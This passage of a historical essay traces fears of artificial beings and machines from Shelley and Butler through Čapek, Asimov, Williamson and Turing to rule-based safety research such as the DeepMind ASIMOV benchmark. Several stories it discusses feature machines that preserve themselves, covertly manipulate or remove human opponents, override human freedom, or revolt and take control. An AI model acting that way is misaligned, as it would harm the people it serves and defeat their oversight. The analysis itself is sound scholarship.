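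Shelley may have taken the idea of runaway breeding from the English economist Thomas Malthus. Moynihan's *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science* describes Malthus as so convinced that populations grow explosively that he did not worry about extinction at all. Victor imagines a competitor to humans multiplying that way, which makes the growth a reason to worry. Shelley could easily have known the theory, since Malthus named her father, the philosopher William Godwin, in the title of his 1798 essay, but this doesn't show that she drew on it.

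### Invention or abandonment

Few people remember *Frankenstein* for the argument in Orkney. Skidelsky (2023) notes that the story is usually read as a metaphor for the danger and folly of giving machines human-like intelligence. Isaac Asimov called the fear behind this reading the "Frankenstein complex". The creature is flesh, not a machine, but the larger question is whether Shelley was warning against invention at all.

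Some of the text supports that reading. Victor tells Robert Walton, the Arctic explorer who rescues him, to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". The creature plans to burn his own body so nobody can study the remains and make another like him. But Victor's considered rule is narrower than a ban and amounts to advice against obsession. He says a study is unlawful if it weakens a person's affections and spoils their taste for simple pleasures. He also urges Walton's frightened sailors to continue north, and almost his last words are that he has failed in his hopes, "yet another may succeed".

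Shelley's background also makes hostility to science less likely. Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* (2026) places her among liberals who believed in natural rights and thought they were watching the end of superstition. The novel's scenes are better evidence, though, because a novelist can depart from her upbringing.

In the rival reading, Victor's fault is deserting the creature he made. When the creature wakes, Victor runs out of the room. The creature finds him in bed and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again. The next day he finds the creature gone, claps his hands for joy, and does not look for him. The creature later pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man shoots him. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, who admits that he is thinking for the first time about what a creator owes his creature.

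Writers still apply the novel to AI. Luzzi (2026) argues in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, an essay published in *Time* on 24 November, that it can help us understand and address the technology. Eleven days earlier, Patricca (2026) gave the abandonment reading in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, writing that Victor's great failure is that he "walked away" and that "We are Victor now." In a 2025 opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, Greenbaum and Gerstein went further, writing that Shelley's lesson "was never about the creation itself".

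The abandonment reading fits the first two-thirds of the novel better than the popular reading does, but Greenbaum and Gerstein overstate it. In Orkney, Victor is deciding whether to create the female at all. Even if he cared for her from the start, her descendants might still crowd out humans. The creature is also a murderer asking for a favour when he gives the account of his fall, and Victor comes to regard that account as sophistry. The newsletter *Strange and Wondrous* observes that modern adaptations tend to humanize the creature and demonize Victor, and so lose Shelley's more ambiguous treatment of both.

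The two readings also support different advice about AI, either not to build it or to build it and stay responsible for it. The novel is not evidence for either course, because Shelley chose how her creature would respond to neglect. Citing his decline as proof that neglected machines become dangerous would be relying on fictional evidence, which means treating a story as if it were an observed case.

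### Extinction without a machine

Shelley returned to the end of humanity in *The Last Man* (1826), this time with a plague as the cause rather than an inventor. The plague spreads across the world in the late twenty-first century and kills almost everyone. Moynihan considers it the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which the rest of nature outlives us. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had described a last man in a French novel in 1805, but in his story God controls how the world ends.

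The plague in Shelley's *The Last Man* has no aims and no maker, so nobody can reason with it, as Victor does with his creature, or decide not to create it. The narrator, Lionel Verney, ends up alone in Rome, with the buildings intact and animals wandering the streets. In 2100 he sets out by boat with a dog and copies of Homer and Shakespeare, in case someone else is still alive.

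## Machines as an evolving species, 1863 to 1935

Victor Frankenstein feared what would happen if his creatures bred. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who ran a sheep farm in New Zealand, argued that machines were already multiplying and that people were breeding them. He made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June.

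Butler combined two recent ideas, machines that make machines and Charles Darwin's theory of evolution. In 1844 the novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had called it the "mystery of mysteries" to watch machines make machines in industrial Manchester. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859, and Butler read it soon after he reached New Zealand. In 1862 Butler published a dialogue about the theory, which Darwin thought so clear and accurate that he sent it to a magazine editor, suggesting it might be reprinted if there was room.

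### The letter of 1863

Butler began by tracing all machinery back to the lever and comparing the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He concluded that machines had advanced in "gigantic strides" while plants and animals had progressed slowly. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes how machines develop, as natural selection shapes living things. He also saw vestigial organs in machines, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept the hot pipe off the table.

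Butler argued that people were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect has done for humans. The governor on a steam engine, which slows the engine when it runs too fast, is an example. He concluded that machines would succeed humans as the rulers of the earth.

Butler first made rule by machines sound pleasant. The machines would feel no envy, greed or ambition. They would treat people as we treat horses and dogs, and people would probably live better than they do now. The machines would be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler added that our taste for meat has on the whole made farm animals happier, which hints that readers should not find the comparison too reassuring.

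This kindness depends entirely on the machines' need for us, and Butler allowed that the need might end. Machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He did not say that this would remove his only reason for expecting kind treatment. More people every day were already spending their lives tending machines, and he called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. Anyone who replied that this was impossible, he argued, proved that people were already slaves.

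That last step is weak, because we could not abolish farming either, and nobody considers us enslaved to it. But Butler had described an unusual way of losing control, in which people depend on machines too much to switch them off, even though the machines never resist. The letter contains two of the four claims in the modern worry, that machines may surpass us and that we may be unable to stop them. It contains little of the other two, because the machines' minds have "no wants" and people do nearly all the work of improving them.

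### Limbs instead of rivals

Two years later, after returning to England, Butler rejected this view in a second piece for *The Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts"). It was published on 29 July 1865 and reprinted in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Without admitting that he was the earlier correspondent, Butler called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and predict "their final triumph over mankind".

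In his new account, a machine is an extra limb. An ape that picked up a stick lengthened its arm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory. A railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people may own at once. These limbs also change the people who use them, because children grow up among the tools their ancestors added.

If machines are limbs, they have no interests of their own that could conflict with people's. A conflict between rich and poor could easily replace the one between people and machines. Butler noted that a rich man commands many limbs while a poor man cannot even get home to England, and he called the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He then partly withdrew this as open to question, but it does follow from his theory, since what matters if machines are limbs is who owns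 them.

### The country that banned its machines

Butler returned to the first view in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator finds a country that gave up advanced machinery about five hundred years earlier, after a scholar's book convinced people that it was dangerous. The ban covers everything invented in the 271 years before it, a cutoff the Erewhonians agreed on after years of arguing over a mangle used by washerwomen.

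The civil war over the ban, between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineering books, but they had used every known improvement in weaponry to win, and the war produced new offensive and defensive weapons. By the time the narrator arrives, antiquarians have worked out again what the wrecked machines did, but custom keeps the ban in place and nobody wants to rebuild them.

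The scholar's case fills three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*. The scholar first argues that machines could become more conscious than they are now, since a mollusc has little consciousness too, and life began on a planet that had none. The scholar also considers a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots straight towards the light from the window. If that is only chemistry, human purposes may be too, and if it is a kind of cunning, machines may have some as well. This is one of the book's best passages for the history of artificial agents, because it describes how something could pursue an aim without anything we would recognise as a mind.

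The scholar fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", not any machine that already exists. He wants people to destroy the most advanced ones while they are still harmless. He also doubts that it will ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine", although Butler had described machines as our moral superiors in 1863.

Two of Butler's arguments go well beyond his letters, and one of them concerns reproduction. As Taylor and Dorin explain, Butler now compared a complicated machine to "a city or society" and asked how many machines had been made without the help of other machines. He argued that no single engine gives birth to another, but that machines as a population reproduce with the help of people, as flowers do with the help of bees.

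The novel's other argument is that the market forces people to keep improving machines. They put enormous effort into making machines "breed better and better" because it pays, and anyone who neglects this falls behind their competitors, so even a manufacturer who dislikes where machinery is heading must buy the newest loom. Meanwhile, machines do so much of the work that a weak body serves as well as a strong one, and over the generations the human body may dwindle until it is "purely rudimentary".

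### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin, and Butler wrote to him to explain (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*). He called the notion that machines would supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible by analogy. He made the same point a month later in the preface to his second edition, without naming the bishop's book.

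Butler then admired Darwin and was anxious not to offend him, so he had a reason to play the chapters down. By 1880 he was accusing Darwin of slighting earlier evolutionists, and in *Unconscious Memory*, published that year, he gave a more earnest account. He had started by asking whether a living thing might be just a very complicated machine. If so, complicated enough machines could be as alive as we are, and we were "certainly doing our best to make them so". He still preferred the theory of limbs, but gave it only a couple of pages in *Erewhon*, partly because "there was more amusement in the other view" and partly because he had lost his copy of the second letter. His memory for details was unreliable. He placed the two letters days or weeks apart, when the gap was two years.

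The publication dates also suggest that he was undecided. On 1 July 1865 a London paper, the *Reasoner*, printed "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter. Four weeks later *The Press* printed the piece in which he called the 1863 view a mistake.

In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of the 2020 book that grew out of their survey, Taylor and Dorin assume that the scholar in *Erewhon* speaks for Butler. That goes too far, given what Butler told Darwin and the rebuttal that the novel also contains. Butler seems to have cared about whether life is a mechanism and to have enjoyed the prophecy without believing it. His disbelief does not make the argument bad, and Alan Turing later cited *Erewhon* in support of the conclusion that Butler had called absurd.

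### Who does the selecting

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal survival, and machines have some version of each. The American botanist Asa Gray pointed this out in 1860, in a review of Darwin's book. In his example, someone fits an old boat with a new rig or rudder, which is variation. People choose the best sorts for each use, improve them further and let the rest go out of service, until one primitive boat has given rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray wrote "If boats could engender" because he knew that boats have no offspring and builders have to copy them. He was using boats to explain Darwin's theory. Predicting the future of machines from that theory, as Butler did, requires a much closer likeness between machines and living things.

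The main difference between the evolution of machines and that of organisms is that people select the machines. An American newsletter made this objection in 1910, after the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had compared the two. Butler had already conceded the point in a footnote to his 1863 letter, where he described "human selection" as faster but less reliable than natural selection.

The concession weakens Butler's argument more than he acknowledged. If buyers choose which machines succeed, machines should become more useful to buyers, much as breeders have made dogs more obedient than wolves. A clock that hid from its owner to avoid being scrapped would not sell. Selection by customers therefore gives us no reason to expect machines to care about their own survival, and some reason to expect that they won't.

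His argument about the market is a partial answer. Each buyer gets what they want, but nobody chooses the overall result, which may be a society that cannot live without its machines. This explains dependence well, but not how a rival with its own aims could arise, which would require the machines to copy themselves and face their own struggle to survive.

"Ye Machine", a talk Alfred Marshall gave in Cambridge around 1867, describes a brain made of wheels joined by loose bands. Whenever two wheels turn together, the band between them tightens, so one wheel later tends to move the other. The machine learns associations this way, and it also learns from good and bad results. A second layer of wheels lets it work through possible future events before it acts.

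If the machine made copies of itself with small accidental differences, the copies best at getting fuel would run longest. People make no choices in this process, so Butler's problem disappears. A drive to secure fuel would emerge even if nobody designed it, because machines without one would stop. Marshall thought that a powerful enough machine might discover laws of nature unknown to us and dig its own coal. He was not alarmed, and suggested that natural selection could also give machines sympathy and a moral character.

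Marshall wanted to see how much of the mind a mechanism could explain, and he drew on the psychologist Alexander Bain, the philosopher Herbert Spencer and Charles Babbage's calculating machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* does not connect the talk with Butler, although Marshall and Butler were writing within a few years of each other.

### Replacement and enfeeblement

Later writers developed two fates for humanity: replacement, in which machines become the dominant or only intelligent beings, and enfeeblement, in which people survive but lose the strength or skill to look after themselves. Enfeeblement could happen much sooner, because it requires only machines good enough to rely on, whereas replacement requires machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves. Neither fate quite fits the domesticated people in Butler's 1863 letter, who are healthy and even improving but no longer in charge.

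George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a conversation between a gloomy narrator and an optimist called Trost. The narrator expects machines to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They will put less skilled workers out of a job first and the cleverest people later, and human bodies will become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" on the way to extinction. The machines that inherit the planet will do everything that people did, including delicate work like language, but they will hold their "mute discussions" without feeling anything. Butler had wondered whether machines might become conscious, while Eliot's narrator is disturbed that they might replace us without ever doing so.

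Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, an idea he may have got from his friend Eliza Savage, but the evidence is inconclusive. Eliot could have reached the same ideas without him. She had read Darwin within days of publication and knew him and Spencer personally, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. When Trost asks where the ideas come from, her narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Her title alludes to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Many readers had taken the anonymous first edition of *Erewhon* for that novel's sequel, so the title may also be a sly reference to Butler.

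Butler's influence on E. M. Forster is much clearer. In his essay "A Book That Influenced Me", Forster named *Erewhon* and praised Butler as "a master of the oblique" who muddles the actual and the impossible until readers cannot tell them apart. It is very reasonable to infer that the book's machine chapters influenced Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909).

In that story people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and plays them music. They exchange ideas and let their bodies waste away. The Machine has a "mending apparatus" to repair its faults, and civilisation ends when the apparatus itself falls into disrepair. People die because they need the Machine and cannot fix it, not because it has any ambition to rule them.

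Forster's version of enfeeblement is also more plausible than the one in *Erewhon*. Butler's scholar relied on heredity, and a human body would take a very long time to become rudimentary even if weakness were no disadvantage. But a society can forget how to repair something in a single generation if nobody teaches the skill.

In "Automata", a story by the English writer S. Fowler Wright published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines replace people without the kind of revolt that Karel Čapek had already staged in his play *R.U.R.* Once the machines no longer need people to service them, they design their own offspring. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the next chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, quotes Wright's comparison of early twentieth-century people admiring a printing press to an ape that pulls branches together for shelter and cannot imagine a cathedral.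 Wright's ideas strongly resemble Butler's, though Taylor and Dorin describe only echoes.

Butler's machines reproduce with human help, and Marshall's vary by accident. Wright's machines design their own successors, which removes the last role Butler left to humans. The pace of improvement therefore no longer depends on human inventors or lucky variations.

In the same year the crystallographer J. D. Bernal offered a way to avoid both fates in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He expected people to replace parts of their bodies with artificial ones, and called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". This is close to Butler's theory of machines as limbs, except that Bernal's limbs would be permanently attached. Bernal also imagined hollow globes in space, ten miles across, whose twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants would build more globes and compete with them for sunlight. These machines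 would reproduce and evolve with people living inside them. He did not expect everyone to agree to this, and thought humanity might split into two species, one mechanical and one natural.

Bernal wanted people to use artificial life to assist them, but not to let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes". Taylor and Dorin conclude that, of the writers they discuss, only Čapek seriously considered controlling how such beings reproduce, and that Bernal saw little hope of control short of giving up technology. Bernal's remark seems to conflict with this, although he did not explain how anyone would enforce the rule.

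The American writer John W. Campbell, later an influential editor of science fiction, wrote both endings within three years. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and machines live together happily, the humans providing creativity and the machines faultless logic. When invaders from another solar system attack, the machines defend humanity by designing a far more intelligent machine, which leads to still better ones. The last of the series defeats the invaders, but by then no humans are left. One of the last two humans had consoled himself that machine evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Campbell published the story 27 years before I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion.

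In "The Machine" (1935), which Campbell published as Don A. Stuart, a human-like people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to build better versions of itself. The machine that results looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence, their manners and the ability to cope alone. They play games, pursue love affairs and worship the Machine as a god. Taylor and Dorin compare their decline with those in *Erewhon* and "The Machine Stops", but offer no evidence that Campbell had read either.

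Both of Campbell's stories depend on well-meaning machines that design better machines, but the people in them meet different fates, so rapid self-improvement alone does not determine what happens to people. In "The Machine," the machine's benevolence does not protect people from harm until it realizes that its help is harming them and leaves the planet so that they will have to learn to live without it.

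## Robots that rebel and robots that obey, 1920 to 1950

Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in Czech in 1920, and it opened in Prague the next year. Its robots kill nearly everyone. The English translation of 1923 softens the ending. The play gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. The machines in John W. Campbell's stories, by contrast, harm people only by helping them too much.

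Čapek's robots are biological. A scientist called Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. A factory on a remote island mixes it in a kneading trough, makes livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves in a mill.

### From cheap labour to revolt

The disaster begins with an attempt to save money. A younger Rossum, an engineer, designs a worker with only the traits that help it work, leaving out others such as a wish to play the piano. Harry Domin, the factory's manager, says the best worker is the cheapest one. A robot costs $150 fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Any factory that does not buy robots will go out of business. Domin admits that every worker in the world will lose their job, but he expects goods to become almost free and poverty to end.

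Ten years later, American workers have revolted and smashed robots, people have armed robots against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering robots.

Meanwhile Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, has been changing the robots. He first works on pain nerves, because robots keep breaking their fingers in machinery without noticing. Later Domin's wife, Helena, asks him to give the robots souls, hoping they would not hate people if they were more like them. He secretly alters a few hundred, mainly in their "irritability". One of them, Radius, tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. She saves him from destruction, and he leads the revolt.

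The robots' manifesto orders them to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work. The managers can still bargain, because robots last about twenty years at most, cannot have children and do not know the formula for making more. The managers vote to trade Rossum's manuscript for their lives, then learn that Helena burned it that morning in the hope of closing the factory. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. He cannot rediscover the formula, but two robots fall in love, and he sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

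The managers disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames his experiment. Busman, the business manager, answers that a few hundred altered robots among millions hardly matter, and blames the total number of robots, which customers' demand had determined. Both are partly right. The altered robots had the motive to revolt but could win only because people had already built and armed millions of others. Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends. The pressure to keep buying resembles Samuel Butler's argument about the market, and Taylor and Dorin also see Butler's idea of collective reproduction in the struggle over the formula, but these are only resemblances.

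The play contains three of the four claims in the modern worry about AI. The robots outdo people in strength and skill, some acquire aims that nobody intended, and people cannot stop them. The fourth claim, self-improvement, is missing, since the robots cannot even copy themselves. Čapek also imagined two methods of control, the secret formula and Domin's plan for "National Robots". Domin would give them different colours and languages and set them against each other so that they could never unite, but the revolt comes before he can try it.

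After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of *R.U.R.* in London, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to an online introduction to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. A reader who treats the play only as a forecast of machine revolt misses the unemployment, the arms sales and the owners' refusal to stop making robots.

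### Asimov's answer

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of the revolt plot by the time he began writing robot stories in 1940. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes his explanation that writers influenced by Frankenstein and Rossum kept telling the same story, in which robots destroy their creator. Asimov wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He named the earlier works he was answering, which is good evidence that they influenced his stories.

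With Campbell, by then his editor, Asimov worked out three laws, which first appeared in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

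These laws would have prevented Čapek's revolt at several points. The First Law forbids robot soldiers, and the Second rules out a robot like Radius, who wants to be master. The Third, like Gall's pain nerves, protects an expensive machine from damage, but it ranks that protection below people's safety and their orders. Asimov's robots cannot choose to break the laws because their makers build the laws into the robots' brains, though Asimov never had to explain how anyone could do that.

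### Why Speedy runs in circles

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. He does not come back, and they find him circling the selenium pool and talking nonsense. One of the men had given the order casually, so Speedy's drive to follow it is weak. There is also a danger at the pool, and Speedy's makers had strengthened his drive to protect himself because he was so expensive.

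Asimov gave no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 12/(1 + d), where d is his distance from the pool in kilometres. The push falls from 12 at the pool to 6 at one kilometre and 2 at five kilometres, and it equals the pull at two kilometres. Speedy retreats if he goes closer, because the push is then stronger, and returns if he goes farther away, because the pull is then stronger. The two balance at every point two kilometres from the pool, so he circles it at that distance.

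It took both the casual order and the stronger drive to trap him. With an ordinary drive of 3/(1 + d), the push never exceeds 3, so the weak order gets him to the pool. With a firm order of strength 15, he reaches it despite the stronger drive. The men try to force him home by making the pool more dangerous, but he settles into a new circle. (In the illustration, raising the 12 to 20 moves the circle out to four kilometres.) Finally one of them walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law outweighs everything else.

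Speedy gets stuck because its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of ranking them. As Asimov worded the laws, the Second overrides the Third whenever they conflict, so even a casual order should win. A strict ranking would make a robot destroy itself to satisfy a whim, and weighing avoids this. But weighing also means that people who know the laws by heart still cannot predict what the robot will do.

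### Rule by helpful machines

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the First Law has a stranger result. Machines manage the world's economy, and small errors have begun to appear in their work. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose to remove a few of their opponents from their positions. The Machines judge this minor harm justified because losing the Machines would hurt humanity far more. Clarke gives another reason, which is that the errors encourage people to think the Machines are fallible and still need human help. On either reading, the Machines manage people without their knowledge.

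In this story, the Machines protect themselves because the First Law forbids them to let people come to harm, and they think people would be worse off without them. No robot rebels, but staying in charge has become an instrumental goal, which the Machines derive from a rule about human safety. When a politician calls this horrible, Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, though she admits that "we can no longer understand our own creations". In a 1985 novel, Asimov turned the Machines' reasoning into a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity's safety above any individual's. Clarke points out that Asimov's robots could take over without using force.

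Jack Williamson had already imagined a less pleasant version in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Sleek black robots arrive in an American town and offer their services free. They follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots soon forbid driving, sharp tools and most hobbies, because almost everything people enjoy carries some risk. If people remain unhappy, the robots operate on their brains so that they no longer mind. The inventor, who designed the robots to end war, tries to destroy the machine that controls them, but fails because he built it to withstand human interference. At the end, the main character sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

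Williamson's story is the clearest early case of robots whose obedience harms the people they serve. A more careful order would have kept the golem from flooding Rabbi Loew's house. Williamson's robots, by contrast, competently follow a general aim that most people would approve of, but it protects only safety, and people also value freedom, work and the right to take risks. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the story with the idea that human values are complex and fragile. Norbert Wiener later brought the related problem of literal obedience into science.

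Campbell published both Asimov and Williamson in the same magazine, so Williamson could easily have known the Three Laws, and his Prime Directive resembles them. This does not prove he was answering Asimov, but his story exposes a weakness in the First Law. A robot that may never let anyone come to harm has a reason to interfere with almost anything a person does. The philosopher Tom Sorell makes a milder version of this objection in an article for Robohub. He thinks the laws suit a robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe, but insists that people need the freedom to harm themselves.

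### Turning the laws into constraints

Asimov's stories reached real engineers. Clarke quotes an account in which Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. The book came out in 1950, when Engelberger was about 25, so the account cannot be quite right, but he could have read the stories earlier in magazines. He admired Asimov enough to ask him for a foreword to a robotics manual. This is evidence that Asimov influenced Engelberger's ambition, but not that he influenced how Engelberger made robots safe.

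Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, examined the laws as a serious design in two articles for the magazine *Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994. He used the stories as thought experiments and found problems with nearly every important word in the laws. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and wrecks the controls, because the robot is much stronger than a person. In another, a robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. Two robots can also commit a murder without either knowingly breaking the First Law, if one poisons a glass of milk and the other serves it.

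Clarke then tried to write down the rules implicit in Asimov's stories. He needed a law against acting outside the laws, another against building robots that do not follow them, a duty for robots to do their jobs, and rules for robots that supervise other robots. He ended up with seven laws, some with several parts, and doubted that even these would always be enough. He concluded that Asimov's stories refute the idea Asimov began with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

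The first half of that conclusion is sound, because an imaginary case can show that a rule is ambiguous, just as it can show a gap in a contract. But the stories are poor evidence of how often rules would fail, because Asimov needed the laws to cause trouble and was grateful for their ambiguity. The failure of one set of rules also does not prove that every set must fail.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make part of Asimov's First Law precise enough for a computer to use, whether in a robot or a software agent. In their example, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk usage to below 90 per cent, and the agent obeys literally by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

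They replaced the word "harm" with two kinds of constraint, which a person fills in with particular conditions:

- **dont-disturb(C)** forbids the agent to make condition C false at any step. If C is true at the start, it must be true after every action.
- **restore(C)** lets the agent make C false for a while. If C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

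For example, C might be "this file still exists or there is a copy on tape". Before the agent adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would make C false. If so, it must copy the file first or free up space another way, and if it can do neither, it refuses the order. A restore constraint suits smaller matters, such as recompressing a file after reading it.

In Weld and Etzioni's system, a dont-disturb constraint always overrides an order, and an order always overrides a restore constraint. The agent cannot get stuck as Speedy does, because it never weighs an order against a danger. The system also has no counterpart to the Third Law. The constraints apply only to changes from the starting state, so an agent need not repair existing damage. This keeps the constraints consistent, since an agent can always satisfy them all by doing nothing.

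That precision requires somebody to list in advance what the agent must not disturb, and nothing stops an agent that knows only about backups from destroying something else. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete information, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world, none of which holds for a robot in a kitchen.

Weld and Etzioni made little progress on the second half of the First Law, which forbids harm through inaction. An agent that had to protect people from themselves might tidy up while people were still working, or refuse useful jobs so that it could spend all its time looking for danger. Williamson's robots and Asimov's Machines come to rule by following the same duty to prevent harm. Weld and Etzioni's agent was safer partly because they left most of that duty out.

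Some later claims to have implemented the First Law were much weaker. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, an article from a rescue-robotics centre, describes a researcher telling the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat, so it would presumably have avoided a stove in the same way as a person.

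### Rules in plain English

In 2009, roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws partly because nobody could program a rule written in English. Language models removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) begins with "Runaround" and introduces a test called ASIMOV. The paper came from Google DeepMind, which was already using language models to control robots. Its "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language included in the model's instructions.

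The researchers used a model to turn hospital injury reports into short scenarios, and altered photographs of homes and offices to add hazards. They also included dilemmas from science fiction. In one scenario, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and is about to leave without putting up a warning sign. The model under test must answer whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it breaks the constitution, and its score is how often its answers match human judgement.

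They also ran the test with a model that they had told to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This reversal shows how much the rules contribute when the model's own judgement is unreliable. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
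| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best constitution overall | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The Three Laws make little difference to a model that already has a fair idea of what harm is. They added only 1.5 percentage points to the score in the normal test, and on the injury questions alone they slightly lowered Gemini's score and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers reversed good and bad, the score with the Three Laws fell by 20 points, because the laws forbid "harm" without explaining what it is. The score with the best constitution fell by only about 7 points. That constitution has 128 detailed rules, which a model generated from everyday scenes and then amended. It is about 298,000 characters long, compared with 370 for Asimov's laws.

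Sermanet and colleagues tried to improve robot constitutions by having a model repeatedly invent a case in which a rule fails and then revise the rule. For example, a strict First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm. This process improved many constitutions, but in their results every amended version of the Three Laws scored lower on average than the original. Allowing exceptions may make a rule wiser, but it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

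Weld and Etzioni had replaced "harm" with a list of conditions that a program could check. The DeepMind team instead used a model's learned judgement, guided it with many specific rules and compared it with people's answers. Their method covers far more situations, but nobody can prove that a robot using it will stay within its rules. In one live demonstration, the system did not allow someone to cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

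Avoiding danger also takes more than recognising it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a successor to the test, found that leading models tended to score lower on video, images and choices of action than on text. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests in which a model can only accept or refuse an instruction, and adds the choice between recovering alone and handing control to a person. Speedy never asked for help, so he would have failed that part.

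## Turing and Wiener bring the stories into science, 1947 to 1964

In February 1947, five months before Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared, the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured on computers to the London Mathematical Society. Gonçalves (2023) recounts in *Irony with a Point* that the physicist Douglas Hartree had recently complained in *The Times* about the phrase "electronic brain", writing that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Turing agreed that this was true of how people then used computers, since they gave them only jobs that somebody had thought out in detail, but he asked whether people always had to use them that way. Over the next seventeen years, Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener both cited stories in arguing that a machine built to follow instructions could still get beyond its makers' control.

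### Two radio talks

In one of his two 1951 BBC radio talks, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described a machine that learns. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about its inner workings teaches it through a typewriter. The machine keeps a record of every remark and of every move it has made in games such as chess. When it has to choose, it looks up similar situations and how its earlier choices turned out. The schoolmaster marks outcomes as good or bad with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine comes to treat other things regularly associated with pleasure as desirable too.

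Turing then assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we would have to expect them to take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

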